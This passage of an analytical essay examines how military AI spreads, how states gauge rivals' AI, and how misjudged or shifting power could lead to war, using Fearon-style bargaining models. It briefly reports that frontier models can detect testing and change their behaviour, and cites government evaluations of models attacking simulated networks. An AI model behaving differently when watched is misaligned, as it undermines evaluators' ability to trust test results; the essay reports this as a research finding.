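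Intelligence analysis and planning are software as well, but they depend on data that agencies keep secret from one another and store in incompatible forms. Davis wrote in 2019 that American defence and intelligence agencies were already using AI-supported data analysis for logistics, planning and transport. Lawrence Livermore was working on neural networks that searched pictures, text and video for signs of weapons proliferation. These uses spread easily because they resemble civilian ones. Planning a campaign is different, mainly because nobody can score the result. In AISI's simulations the model either takes over the network or fails, whereas a staff officer may not learn whether a war plan works until there is a war. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has advanced more on problems with a clear right and wrong answer. An armed force could give every headquarters a planning assistant within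 a year but need several more years to learn when to overrule it.

Submarine tracking is by far the slowest of the three. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's faint magnetic trace from the background and to combine it with other kinds of signal. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconducting sensors detect magnetic disturbances extremely well, and Pruet and colleagues think warmer ones would be more practical to deploy, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even with perfect software, a navy would have to manufacture the sensors, put them in the right parts of the ocean, supply them with power, get their data ashore and replace them when they fail. The effect on deterrence would depend on how many submarines such a system could follow at once.

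In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 it has made a century's worth of progress. Sensing would then be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the time the Columbia class, the American missile submarines now under construction, retires. The last of the twelve planned boats would not yet have made its first deployment.

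The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it applies only to research. Suppose a new tracking system would normally take ten years to research and eight to build and install. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would take one year, and the whole system would still take nine. If AI also halved the time for building and installation, the total would fall to five years. That would alarm a country whose submarines are due to serve for forty years, but the country would have several years to notice ships laying sensors.

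### The case for slow diffusion

A state that invents a weapon may not benefit from it. Michael Horowitz explains why with what he calls adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Whether a state can adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it needs and how much the armed forces have to reorganise. Reorganising is harder for organisations that are older, define their main task narrowly or spend little on experiments.

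Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the Japanese and American navies had done more to build fleets around naval aircraft. If adopting AI also depends on both money and organizational change, software that is cheap to buy could spread widely among armed forces while few of them make real use of it. A leading military power might even do worse than its challengers, because it would have to give up more habits that have served it well.

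In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that people improved continually and eventually used almost everywhere. Such technologies change armed forces through many separate applications over a long time. They also rely on civilian skills, so Ding and Dafoe expect the greatest military benefit to go to the country whose wider economy adopts the technology most thoroughly. The first factories to use electricity often just replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor, and their owners gained little from the change until they redesigned the factory.

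AI might be able to help redesign the organizations that adopt it, which electricity could not do for factories. A model that writes software can help connect itself to an old database. It can also draft training material and play the enemy in exercises, and it may shorten the research behind new sensors and weapons. The technologies that Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe use as evidence could do little of this, which is a serious weakness in the historical comparison.

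It is much less clear how far the reply succeeds. Pruet and colleagues report that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science, and they contrast two opinions that political leaders hear. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if it lets researchers get good predictions from wrong theories.

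The disagreement is about which step causes the delay. Better models should shorten it considerably if it comes from a shortage of programmers, but much less if it comes from waiting for legal approval, winning commanders' trust or having too few ships to lay sensors. Maven suggests that much of the delay is of the second kind, at least in peacetime. So the case for slow diffusion looks strong for submarine tracking and fairly weak for cyber operations, with intelligence and planning somewhere in between.

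### Who fields first

A simple calculation shows how a lead in models can disappear, or even become a military disadvantage. Let the leader be *L* months ahead in models and need *T* months to field a capability once it has the model. The follower needs *L* months to obtain a comparable model and another *F* months to field it. The leader therefore fields at month *T* and the follower at month *L* + *F*, which makes the leader's military lead

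*L* + *F* − *T*.

Suppose that the leader's model is four months ahead, but the leader takes 36 months to field the capability and the follower takes 24. The lead in fielding is then 4 + 24 − 36 = −8 months, so the follower fields the capability eight months earlier despite having the worse model. A follower might be quicker because it can copy the leader's doctrine, has less old equipment to connect, or feels more threatened.

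If both need only one month, the lead is 4 + 1 − 1, or four months, and the follower's advantage is gone. A rival that learns of the new model on the day it exists also has only one month to prepare, instead of 36. If the rival takes six weeks to find out, it gets no warning.

The reply to the diffusion argument fits into the same calculation. If AI speeds up fielding on both sides by the same factor, the follower's twelve-month advantage in fielding shrinks by that factor, while the leader's four-month lead in models does not change. At double speed, the follower still fields first by two months. At triple speed, they finish together, and beyond that the leader finishes first. If only the leader speeds up, cutting its fielding time from 36 months to 18 while the follower still needs 24, the leader finishes ten months ahead. Faster integration therefore shifts the advantage from the side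 with the more adaptable armed forces to the side with the better models.

The formula compares only the dates on which two states field the same capability, so it leaves out anything better the leader may have fielded by the time the follower catches up. It also doesn't measure how much the capability is worth, and being first with a slightly better planning assistant may be worth nothing.

### How large the gap is now

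The most careful recent estimate of *L* is for cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. The overall gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By December the NCSC was citing a gap of four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

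One company's lead over another can be even shorter. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, although Anthropic had presented its model as exceptional.

AISI's estimate measures the gap between open and closed models, and does not cover *T* or *F*. It is also not an estimate of the gap between the United States and China. The leading closed models in AISI's tests were American and the two open ones Chinese, but either country may have something better that it has not released. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber, and against assuming that open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they matched earlier models.

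The capability gap that a lead of a few months produces depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. If it doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, the same leads correspond to tasks only about 1.4 and 1.8 times as long.

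No public source gives good values for *T* and *F*, but in a slow project a slightly faster follower can overcome a seven-month lead. If a capability takes the leader seven years to field, roughly as long as Maven took, a follower that is 10 per cent quicker saves more than eight months and fields it first. For a cyber tool that takes three months, the same 10 per cent saves only about nine days, so the leader keeps nearly all of its lead.

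## What rivals can know about each other's AI

A government assessing a rival's AI has to work out four things: what the rival's most capable known model can do, whether it has a better one that it has not released, how far its armed forces have connected AI to their systems, and what its leaders intend. Good evidence on one of these often helps little with the others. An analyst who counts a country's computer chips, for example, can learn a little about which models it could train, but nothing about whether its navy uses them.

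| Unknown | What outsiders can see | What mostly stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the best known model can do | Published test results, and the model itself if anyone can download or rent it | What it can do without safeguards, or with far more computing power |
| Whether a better model exists | Data centres, power supply, chip purchases, company announcements | Which model the computers are training, and how good it is |
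| How far the armed forces use AI | Contracts, purchasing notices, exercises | Classified connections, and how much commanders trust the system |
| What the rival intends | Speeches, published strategies, spending | Private decisions, and what leaders would do in a crisis |

### What shows from outside

Frontier models need large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use a lot of land and electricity. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, lists computing capacity, energy use and published test results among the signs governments could use to follow one another's progress. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. They suggest tracking "national inference compute", the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output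 of a given quality.

These figures measure capacity, and rivals can learn very little from them about how it is used. Pruet and colleagues worry that an important discovery could be made in a small data centre and that an adversary would find it essentially impossible to see. Military research used to need many people and huge investments, which rivals could observe.

Published models are much easier to study. Foreign analysts can download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models, and they can try many American commercial models, though only with the safeguards on.

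Espionage may give an even better view. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. A government that steals a finished model can test it as thoroughly as its owner did, whereas it could not test a missile from a photograph. In this respect AI is easier to assess than older weapons. But a stolen copy reveals only one model at one date, and the victim may not know what the thief has learned.

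Unreleased models are a bigger problem. In August 2026 foreign governments could learn about Astra before its release by reading OpenAI's announcement. If the company had kept quiet, or Astra had belonged to a military laboratory, they would have needed spies. Brundage reported in 2025 that outside testing before a release took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back finished models for many months. Commercial competition had probably narrowed the gap between the best model and the best public model, but safety worries like OpenAI's could widen it again.

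Two versions of a model can share a name but differ in what they can do. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested never took over the simulated industrial network, but the version it tested a month later sometimes did. A rival that had studied only the earlier version would have underestimated the later one.

Tests also stop being informative when models master them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, so the results do not show which model is better or how much harder a network either could defeat. Even on this network, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate remains uncertain after 12 successes in 12 runs, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

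A rival's military use of AI is harder to observe than its models. Contracts and purchasing notices do not show whether anyone relies on a system. Errors also multiply when an analyst combines several estimates. For example, an analyst might estimate a rival's computing power to within 20 per cent, the capability its developers get from that computing power to within a factor of two, and the share of that capability that reaches the armed forces to within a factor of three. If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of about seven (1.2 × 2 × 3).

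Intentions leave the least physical evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese analysts have to interpret President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the 2024 advice to Congress to start a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They could reasonably conclude that the American government is seeking dominance, although private firms looking for customers do most of the country's AI development.

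### Why AI is hard to count

An estimate of a rival's planes or missiles may be badly wrong, but both sides agree on what these weapons are and roughly what each one can do. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. A single model can run as one copy or a hundred thousand, and its value depends on what its users connect it to.

Rendall and colleagues also describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, insufficiently scientific and often inaccurate. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour, so even a developer's own results may mislead it. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. One might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its networks. Two states could then go to war with both expecting to win.

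But Rendall and colleagues also think disbelief in superintelligence could reduce the danger. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. That might change if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

Interviews by Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI show how unsettled official opinion is. The team thanks 18 people for speaking to it, most of them former American officials or leaders of national laboratories, and reports that none felt able to predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped to start Project Maven, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues warn of a "false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because scientists cannot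 tell them whether the preparations will be necessary. OpenAI, which sells the technology, interviewed only people based in the United States, so the interviews are much better evidence of uncertainty in Washington than of what Beijing believes.

AI might also make other secrets harder to keep. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and hid it for years before outsiders published the idea. A capable enough model might rediscover such a secret without stealing anything. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the OpenAI team that enemies could find American forces through patterns in their operations. Each side might therefore learn more about the other's ordinary forces while knowing less about its AI.

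Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI's effect on deterrence will probably depend as much on what states think it does as on what it can do. His example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel meant to help find submarines. Some observers thought that vessels like it could make the oceans transparent, while others doubted that their sensors could detect deeply submerged submarines or that they could search such large areas. Johnson thinks the mere perception of a new threat to nuclear forces would create distrust between rivals, particularly when one of them has a much weaker force.

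That is convincing for a crisis lasting days, when nobody has time to check, but less so over ten years, because a state that fears for its submarines can run trials, change its patrols and find out how worried it should be. Perceptions can last longer when nobody can check them, as with a rival's unreleased model.

### How a disagreement about strength can lead to war

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably go should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995) examines what prevents them from doing so in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

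Suppose two states are disputing something divisible, such as territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Each values war at its chance of winning minus the cost of fighting, and refuses any settlement worth less than that. If both put their chances at 50 per cent, and war would cost each 5 per cent of the stake, each needs at least 45 per cent. Any division between 45–55 and 55–45 satisfies both.

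If each gives itself a 60 per cent chance instead, each demands at least 55 per cent. The demands add up to 110 per cent, so no division satisfies both. But if war would cost each side 15 per cent, each would accept 45 per cent and a bargain exists again. In general, no bargain exists when

*p* + *r* − 1 > *a* + *b*,

where *p* and *r* are the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, and *a* and *b* are their costs as shares of the stake. In the example, the estimates exceed 100 per cent by 20 points. That is more than the combined cost of 10 points in the first case and less than the 30 points in the second.

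Fearon does not think such a disagreement explains a war by itself. Rational governments would realise that their rival's confidence might rest on something they had not seen, and both could gain by comparing information. They often don't share it, because each also wants a better deal. A government can exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare. Its rival knows this and discounts what it says about its strength.

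In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means 90 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own relatively untested army. According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise but had no good way to show its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. Fearon offers the case as an illustration and admits that nobody had yet fully worked out the theory of hidden capabilities.

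Rivals can also disbelieve sincere statements of intent. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. A government that warned today that it would treat an AI-assisted attack on its nuclear command network as an act of war might also be disbelieved.

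Nuclear-armed states usually do better by settling than by fighting. If a government's losses in a war would equal the value of the whole stake, a 60 per cent chance of winning makes war worth minus 40 per cent of the stake, and almost any settlement is better. Fearon's mechanism is more dangerous in a limited conflict, or when a government believes that AI has reduced its likely losses by letting it disable the other side's forces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies his theory to superintelligence, treats expected shifts in power as a greater danger than hidden information.

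### Why untested capabilities make it worse

When a weapon has been in service for years, both sides have watched it in exercises and perhaps in other countries' wars, so their estimates of its performance are fairly close. An untested system has no such record, and its owner holds most of what evidence there is.

Suppose two states agree that each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war without AI. Each then builds a secret system that would add 20 percentage points to its chances if it worked. Having seen its own test results, each thinks its system is 80 per cent likely to work, which adds 16 points on average. Each knows very little about the other's system and gives it a 10 per cent chance of working, which subtracts two points. Both now put their own chances of winning at 64 per cent, so their estimates add up to 128 per cent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per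 cent of the stake by fighting, no bargain exists. If each would lose 15 per cent, a bargain is still possible, but each side needs at least 49 per cent of the stake, which leaves almost no room for error.

This result depends on each side dismissing what it cannot see. If each gave the rival's system the same 80 per cent chance as its own, both would be back at 50 per cent. Governments that fear one another's secrets are therefore less likely to go to war out of this kind of overconfidence, but they have more reason to build up their arms.

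Fearon also considers that two governments with the same information may reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated. He leaves this out of his strict theory, which assumes perfect reasoning. For AI, such disagreement may matter about as much as secrecy. Even OpenAI, with full access to Astra, needed 25 days to decide whether the model had reached its critical cyber threshold.

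### Concealing or revealing a capability

A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but that knowledge may help the rival find a way to defeat it. Green and Long (2017) introduce this problem in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but does not announce it in time to deter an attack. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival might not be able to counter it.

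In an example using Fearon's arithmetic, a secret system raises one state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 70 per cent, and each side would lose 5 per cent of the stake by fighting, whatever the outcome. The owner will accept no less than 65 per cent of the stake. Its rival still believes the chances are even and wants at least 45 per cent, so they cannot agree. If the owner reveals the system and the rival has no answer to it, they can settle at around 70–30. If the rival finds a complete countermeasure, they settle at around 50–50, and the owner has lost its advantage by revealing the system.

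Let *q* be the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure. Revealing the system is worth 70 − 20*q* to the owner on average, and keeping it secret and fighting is worth 65, so the owner gains by revealing it only if *q* is below 25 per cent. A state therefore has most reason to keep secret the systems that are easiest to counter, and these secrets are also the most likely to leave its rival overconfident.

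Many cyber weapons are of this kind because they rely on software flaws that a defender can repair. A general ability to find such flaws is safer to reveal, since its owner can find new ones. OpenAI did roughly this in its announcement about Astra, which revealed that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems but did not identify any weakness that defenders could repair. Computing capacity is safer still to reveal, partly because rivals can already see much of it.

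Two things complicate the choice of whether to reveal an AI capability. First, revealing a technology may help it spread, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed with Green and Long in *Correspondence*. Second, companies make many of the disclosures, to attract customers and investors or to satisfy regulators. A firm may exaggerate for commercial reasons, as sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing with Mythos Preview, so foreign intelligence services have to judge whether the capability it claims is real.

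A state can also use disclosure to make a rival spend money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several American cases, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981 and which the Pentagon acknowledged only in 1988. By then the United States had operational aircraft, and the Soviet Union had to consider whether its expensive air defences could still find them. Disclosing an AI system may put less pressure on a rival that can train a similar model within months.

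### The missile gap

During the missile gap, the Soviet Union publicised its successful 1957 missile test and hid how few missiles it had built. Khrushchev then boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| American projection made in 1959 | 140 to 200 |
| American intelligence estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
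| Number that historians usually give | About 4 |

The 1959 projection was therefore at least 35 times too high, and even the corrected estimate was more than double the real number. Khrushchev's bluff gained him some prestige. But the missile gap it suggested became an issue in the 1960 presidential election and helped to justify the kind of American force he had most reason to fear, a huge programme that eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

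Once the United States knew the truth, it had to decide whether to reveal it. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He thereby exposed the Soviet bluff and let Soviet leaders know that their weakness was no longer secret. Within a year Khrushchev was sending missiles to Cuba. He had several motives, so the speech can be only part of the explanation.

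The missile gap fits Fearon's argument better than Green and Long's, which concerns states with real capabilities to hide. It also shows that overestimating a rival can prevent one danger while increasing another, since Americans who believed in a Soviet lead were unlikely to attack out of overconfidence. A similar bluff about AI could last longer. A government could demonstrate one impressive model and claim that its armed forces used it everywhere, and satellite photographs would do little to disprove the claim.

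### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative studied interceptors on the ground and in space, and weapons that would destroy missiles with beams of energy. The United States had revealed its ambition long before it had the capability. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research just to learn enough to decide sensibly about beam weapons.

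Reagan's missile defence programme affected diplomacy even though the United States never deployed the defences he had described. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down largely because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Soviet scientists were advising that decoys and extra missiles could defeat such a defence at much lower cost. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on the programme a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December.

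Historians still disagree about how much the Strategic Defense Initiative influenced Soviet policy. It was clearly important at Reykjavik, but the later treaty suggests that its influence declined as Soviet leaders paid more attention to the technical problems and the cheaper countermeasures. The American government could not have shown them whether the system would work by sharing its secrets, because it did not know either. Fearon's theory deals with information that one side has and the other lacks. In this case, as with superintelligence, both sides were largely ignorant, and their leaders disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility that the technology would work.

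Testing did not remove the doubt. In June 1984 an American interceptor hit a dummy warhead over the Pacific in the Homing Overlay Experiment, another of Mahnken's cases. Ten years later, congressional auditors reported that the Army had planned to fake a hit during the test series by blowing up the target after a near miss, to mislead the Soviet Union. The early interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the Army had dropped the plan before the successful test. A published AI demonstration would be at least as easy to fake.

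### Would faster development bring clarity?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection by her and her colleagues, that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan for itself across many fields. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge one another's strength, intentions and limits. She points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union accompanied crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AI developed faster and governments could watch it develop, they would form stable expectations sooner.

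She adds that AGI might itself reduce misunderstanding. Governments and companies could build separate simulators that follow common rules, and use them to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a troop movement. Rivals whose forecasts largely agreed would be less likely to surprise each other.

Hypothetical numbers illustrate the first half of this argument. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1 per cent chance of a major war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Shortening the period to five years at the same annual risk cuts the total to about 5 per cent. But if the faster pace raises the annual risk to 4 per cent, the five-year total is again about 18 per cent. Her conclusion holds only if the annual risk grows by a smaller factor than the period shrinks.

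There is good reason to think it would grow. Information goes out of date faster when models improve faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a six-month-old assessment is too low by a factor of about 1.7. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the factor is about 2.4. Brundage also argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the pace of change makes international crises likely.

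Kreps's timing forecasts make the comparison harder. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it further would gain very little.

The larger problem is that Kreps takes for granted the openness needed for clarity. In her scenario, important governments and companies can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She recognises that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and suggests that states could open up gradually. But a fast race between secretive governments would leave them just as ignorant, with less time to correct mistakes. The missile gap closed because American intelligence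 improved, and building missiles faster would not have helped.

Shared simulators would help with only part of what Fearon describes. They might reduce disagreements between governments that reason differently from the same facts, but they could not reveal a hidden weapon or a secret war plan, because no government would enter either into a system whose results its rival could see.

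## When an expected shift in power invites attack

Two governments can agree exactly on how strong each of them is today and still go to war, if both expect one of them to be much stronger in a few years. The other may decide to fight while it still has a fair chance. That decision makes sense only if the government believes five things:

1. A large shift in power is coming.
2. The rival will use its new strength to take what the declining state values.
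3. No promise by the rival can prevent this.
4. An attack now would stop the shift.
5. The attack would cost less than the decline.

Arguments for expecting such a war over AI mostly concern the first premise, and arguments against it mostly concern the fifth. Theorists have done the most careful work on the third.

### Why a promise may not be enough

The rising state would usually prefer to avoid the war too, since its position improves with time, so it has good reason to promise not to abuse its strength later. But both governments can see that once it is stronger, it will be able to break the promise at little risk, because its rival will no longer be able to resist effectively. A rising state therefore cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem. Fearon's 1995 article treats this as a cause of war separate from private information, since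 it can lead to war even if nobody is bluffing or mistaken. The rising state may even intend to keep its promise.

A rising state could try to compensate its rival in advance, but it can give away only what it has now. If the declining state stands to lose more than that in later years, no bargain satisfies both. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found the same mechanism behind several apparently different causes of war, including preventive attack, the advantage of striking first, and disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power leaves one side better off fighting than accepting anything its rival can credibly offer.

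Even a rival that believes today's American leaders may fear their successors, or fear that the same leaders will become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type-shift problem. In their model, *c* is the harm the threatened state would suffer from fighting, *V* is the harm it would suffer from being dominated by the stronger state, and *p* is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive by the time it has overwhelming power. The threatened state attacks if *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, the threatened state attacks when *p* is above 10 per cent.

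### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a source of income worth 1 a year. Each values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The winner of a war would take all of it. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 20 per cent chance after the shift, and war costs it 2 at either date. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it now and 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 after the shift.

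If the two states stay at peace, the most the rising state can offer this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year it need offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 3 if the shift has not happened and 0 if it has. Let *q* be the probability that the shift is real. Peace is then worth

1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *q*) = 3.7 − 2.7*q*.

War is worth more than this when *q* exceeds about 0.26. A government that puts the chance of the shift at slightly more than one in four will attack, even though it thinks the shift would probably never happen.

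The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 4, fighting now is worth 1, the same as peace when the shift is certain. At any higher cost, no shift can justify war. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than the disputed thing was worth, so the example seems to rule out preventive war between states that can devastate each other.

It does so only because the declining state can lose no more than the stake. A government that expects occupation or overthrow will value that outcome below zero. Suppose war costs 8, so that fighting now is worth −3, and subjugation is worth −10. Peace is then worth 1 − 9*q*, and the government attacks if *q* exceeds about 0.44. If subjugation is worth −20, the threshold falls to about 0.22. So a very costly war can still look worthwhile to leaders who believe their state's survival is at risk, which is why the more alarming arguments about AI are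 usually about survival.

The speed of a shift matters as well as its size. In the original example, where the shift is certain, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will drop from 50 per cent to below about 42 per cent within the year. If the drop is smaller, the rising state can prevent an attack by making concessions. A fall of 30 percentage points spread evenly over ten years stays within that limit each year, so the two states can keep settling, although the declining state ends up as weak as it would after a sudden fall of the same size.

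### Waiting to find out

The declining state in the example has to attack now or accept the risk. A long latency period would let it wait, gather intelligence, and attack only if the shift proves real.

Suppose the shift would take two years instead of one, and the government will know for certain after the first year whether the shift is coming. The government receives the stake, worth 1, during that first year. It would still have a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacked in the second year, so its position then is worth at least 3 whatever it has learned. Waiting is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it is better than attacking immediately, which is worth 3, however likely the shift is. Waiting would still be better if the rival handed over only part of the stake, as long as that share was above 0.3.

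Intelligence is rarely that good. If the government has an even chance of recognising a real shift in time, and there are no false alarms, it should attack immediately only when *q* exceeds about 0.52, which is still twice the threshold for a government that learns nothing by waiting.

A short latency period removes the option, because a government that expects little or no warning must act on a forecast or not act at all. *ai takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on why states might fight while AI improves very quickly, adds that people may not grasp the strategic implications of the latest technology, let alone of what is expected within a year. They could make large errors while appearing to act reasonably.

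Uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished by an Argentine defence university. In the example, the outcome depends on whether waiting would reduce the uncertainty before it was too late.

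Most known military uses of AI would not cause the dangerous kind of power shift, one that is large, lasting and sudden. Cyber tools arrive quickly but give a short-lived advantage, while submarine tracking would matter far more but arrive slowly. Superintelligence would cause such a shift if it could speed up factory construction and military training as well as research. Most of the case for a preventive war over AI rests on that large assumption.

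### When the rival hides its investment

In the worked example, the shift happens without either country choosing it, as it might when one country's economy grows faster than the other's. But most large, rapid shifts in military power follow from a decision to build something. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show in *Known Unknowns* (2014) how much this changes the argument.

Suppose each state can see whether the other is building a new weapon, and both know that building it would provoke an attack. Then neither state builds it, and the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without anyone carrying it out.

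If the rival can hide its investment, it may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when the other state can no longer stop it. The other state knows this, so it may attack on ambiguous evidence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is secretly arming. Spies would report suspicious activity 90 per cent of the time if it were arming and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. After a suspicious report, the chance that it is arming is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53 per cent. That is well above the threshold of 26 per cent, so the state attacks, even though there is a 47 per cent chance that the rival was not arming.

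Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. An effective threat discourages states from arming and makes the attacker willing to act on weaker evidence. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The threat of attack is unlikely to keep the peace by deterring investment in AI. A government can cancel a weapons programme to avoid an attack, but it can hardly cancel its country's commercial AI industry, which is the part of the investment that rivals can see. Rivals who threatened to attack any military AI project would have to rely on evidence that is nearly always ambiguous.

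### How well the premises fit AI

Katzke and Futerman set demanding conditions for the first premise. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and improved military capability extremely fast, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. They assume that both conditions hold in order to criticise people who want a race, but do not claim to have shown this.

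In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts described by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these experts were forecasting something nobody has observed, and fielding new technology would not speed up as much as inventing it. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think spying would make any advantage short-lived.

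The second premise concerns intentions. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. The *q* in the worked example must therefore be the probability that all three are true. A government that gave each a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the combined probability at about 22 per cent, just below the threshold for war. At 70 per cent each, the combined probability would be about 34 per cent and the government would attack.

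Beijing has some reason to give the third a high probability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He does not speak for the American government, but that may not matter much to foreign officials. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

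The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Data centres and chip factories are large, fixed targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though it was striking a wartime enemy, not trying to stop an AI project. However, destroying one data centre may leave a copy of the model in another, and the researchers will still know how they trained it. Chip factories are harder to replace, but bombing them would also hurt the attacker if it bought chips from them or from the same suppliers.

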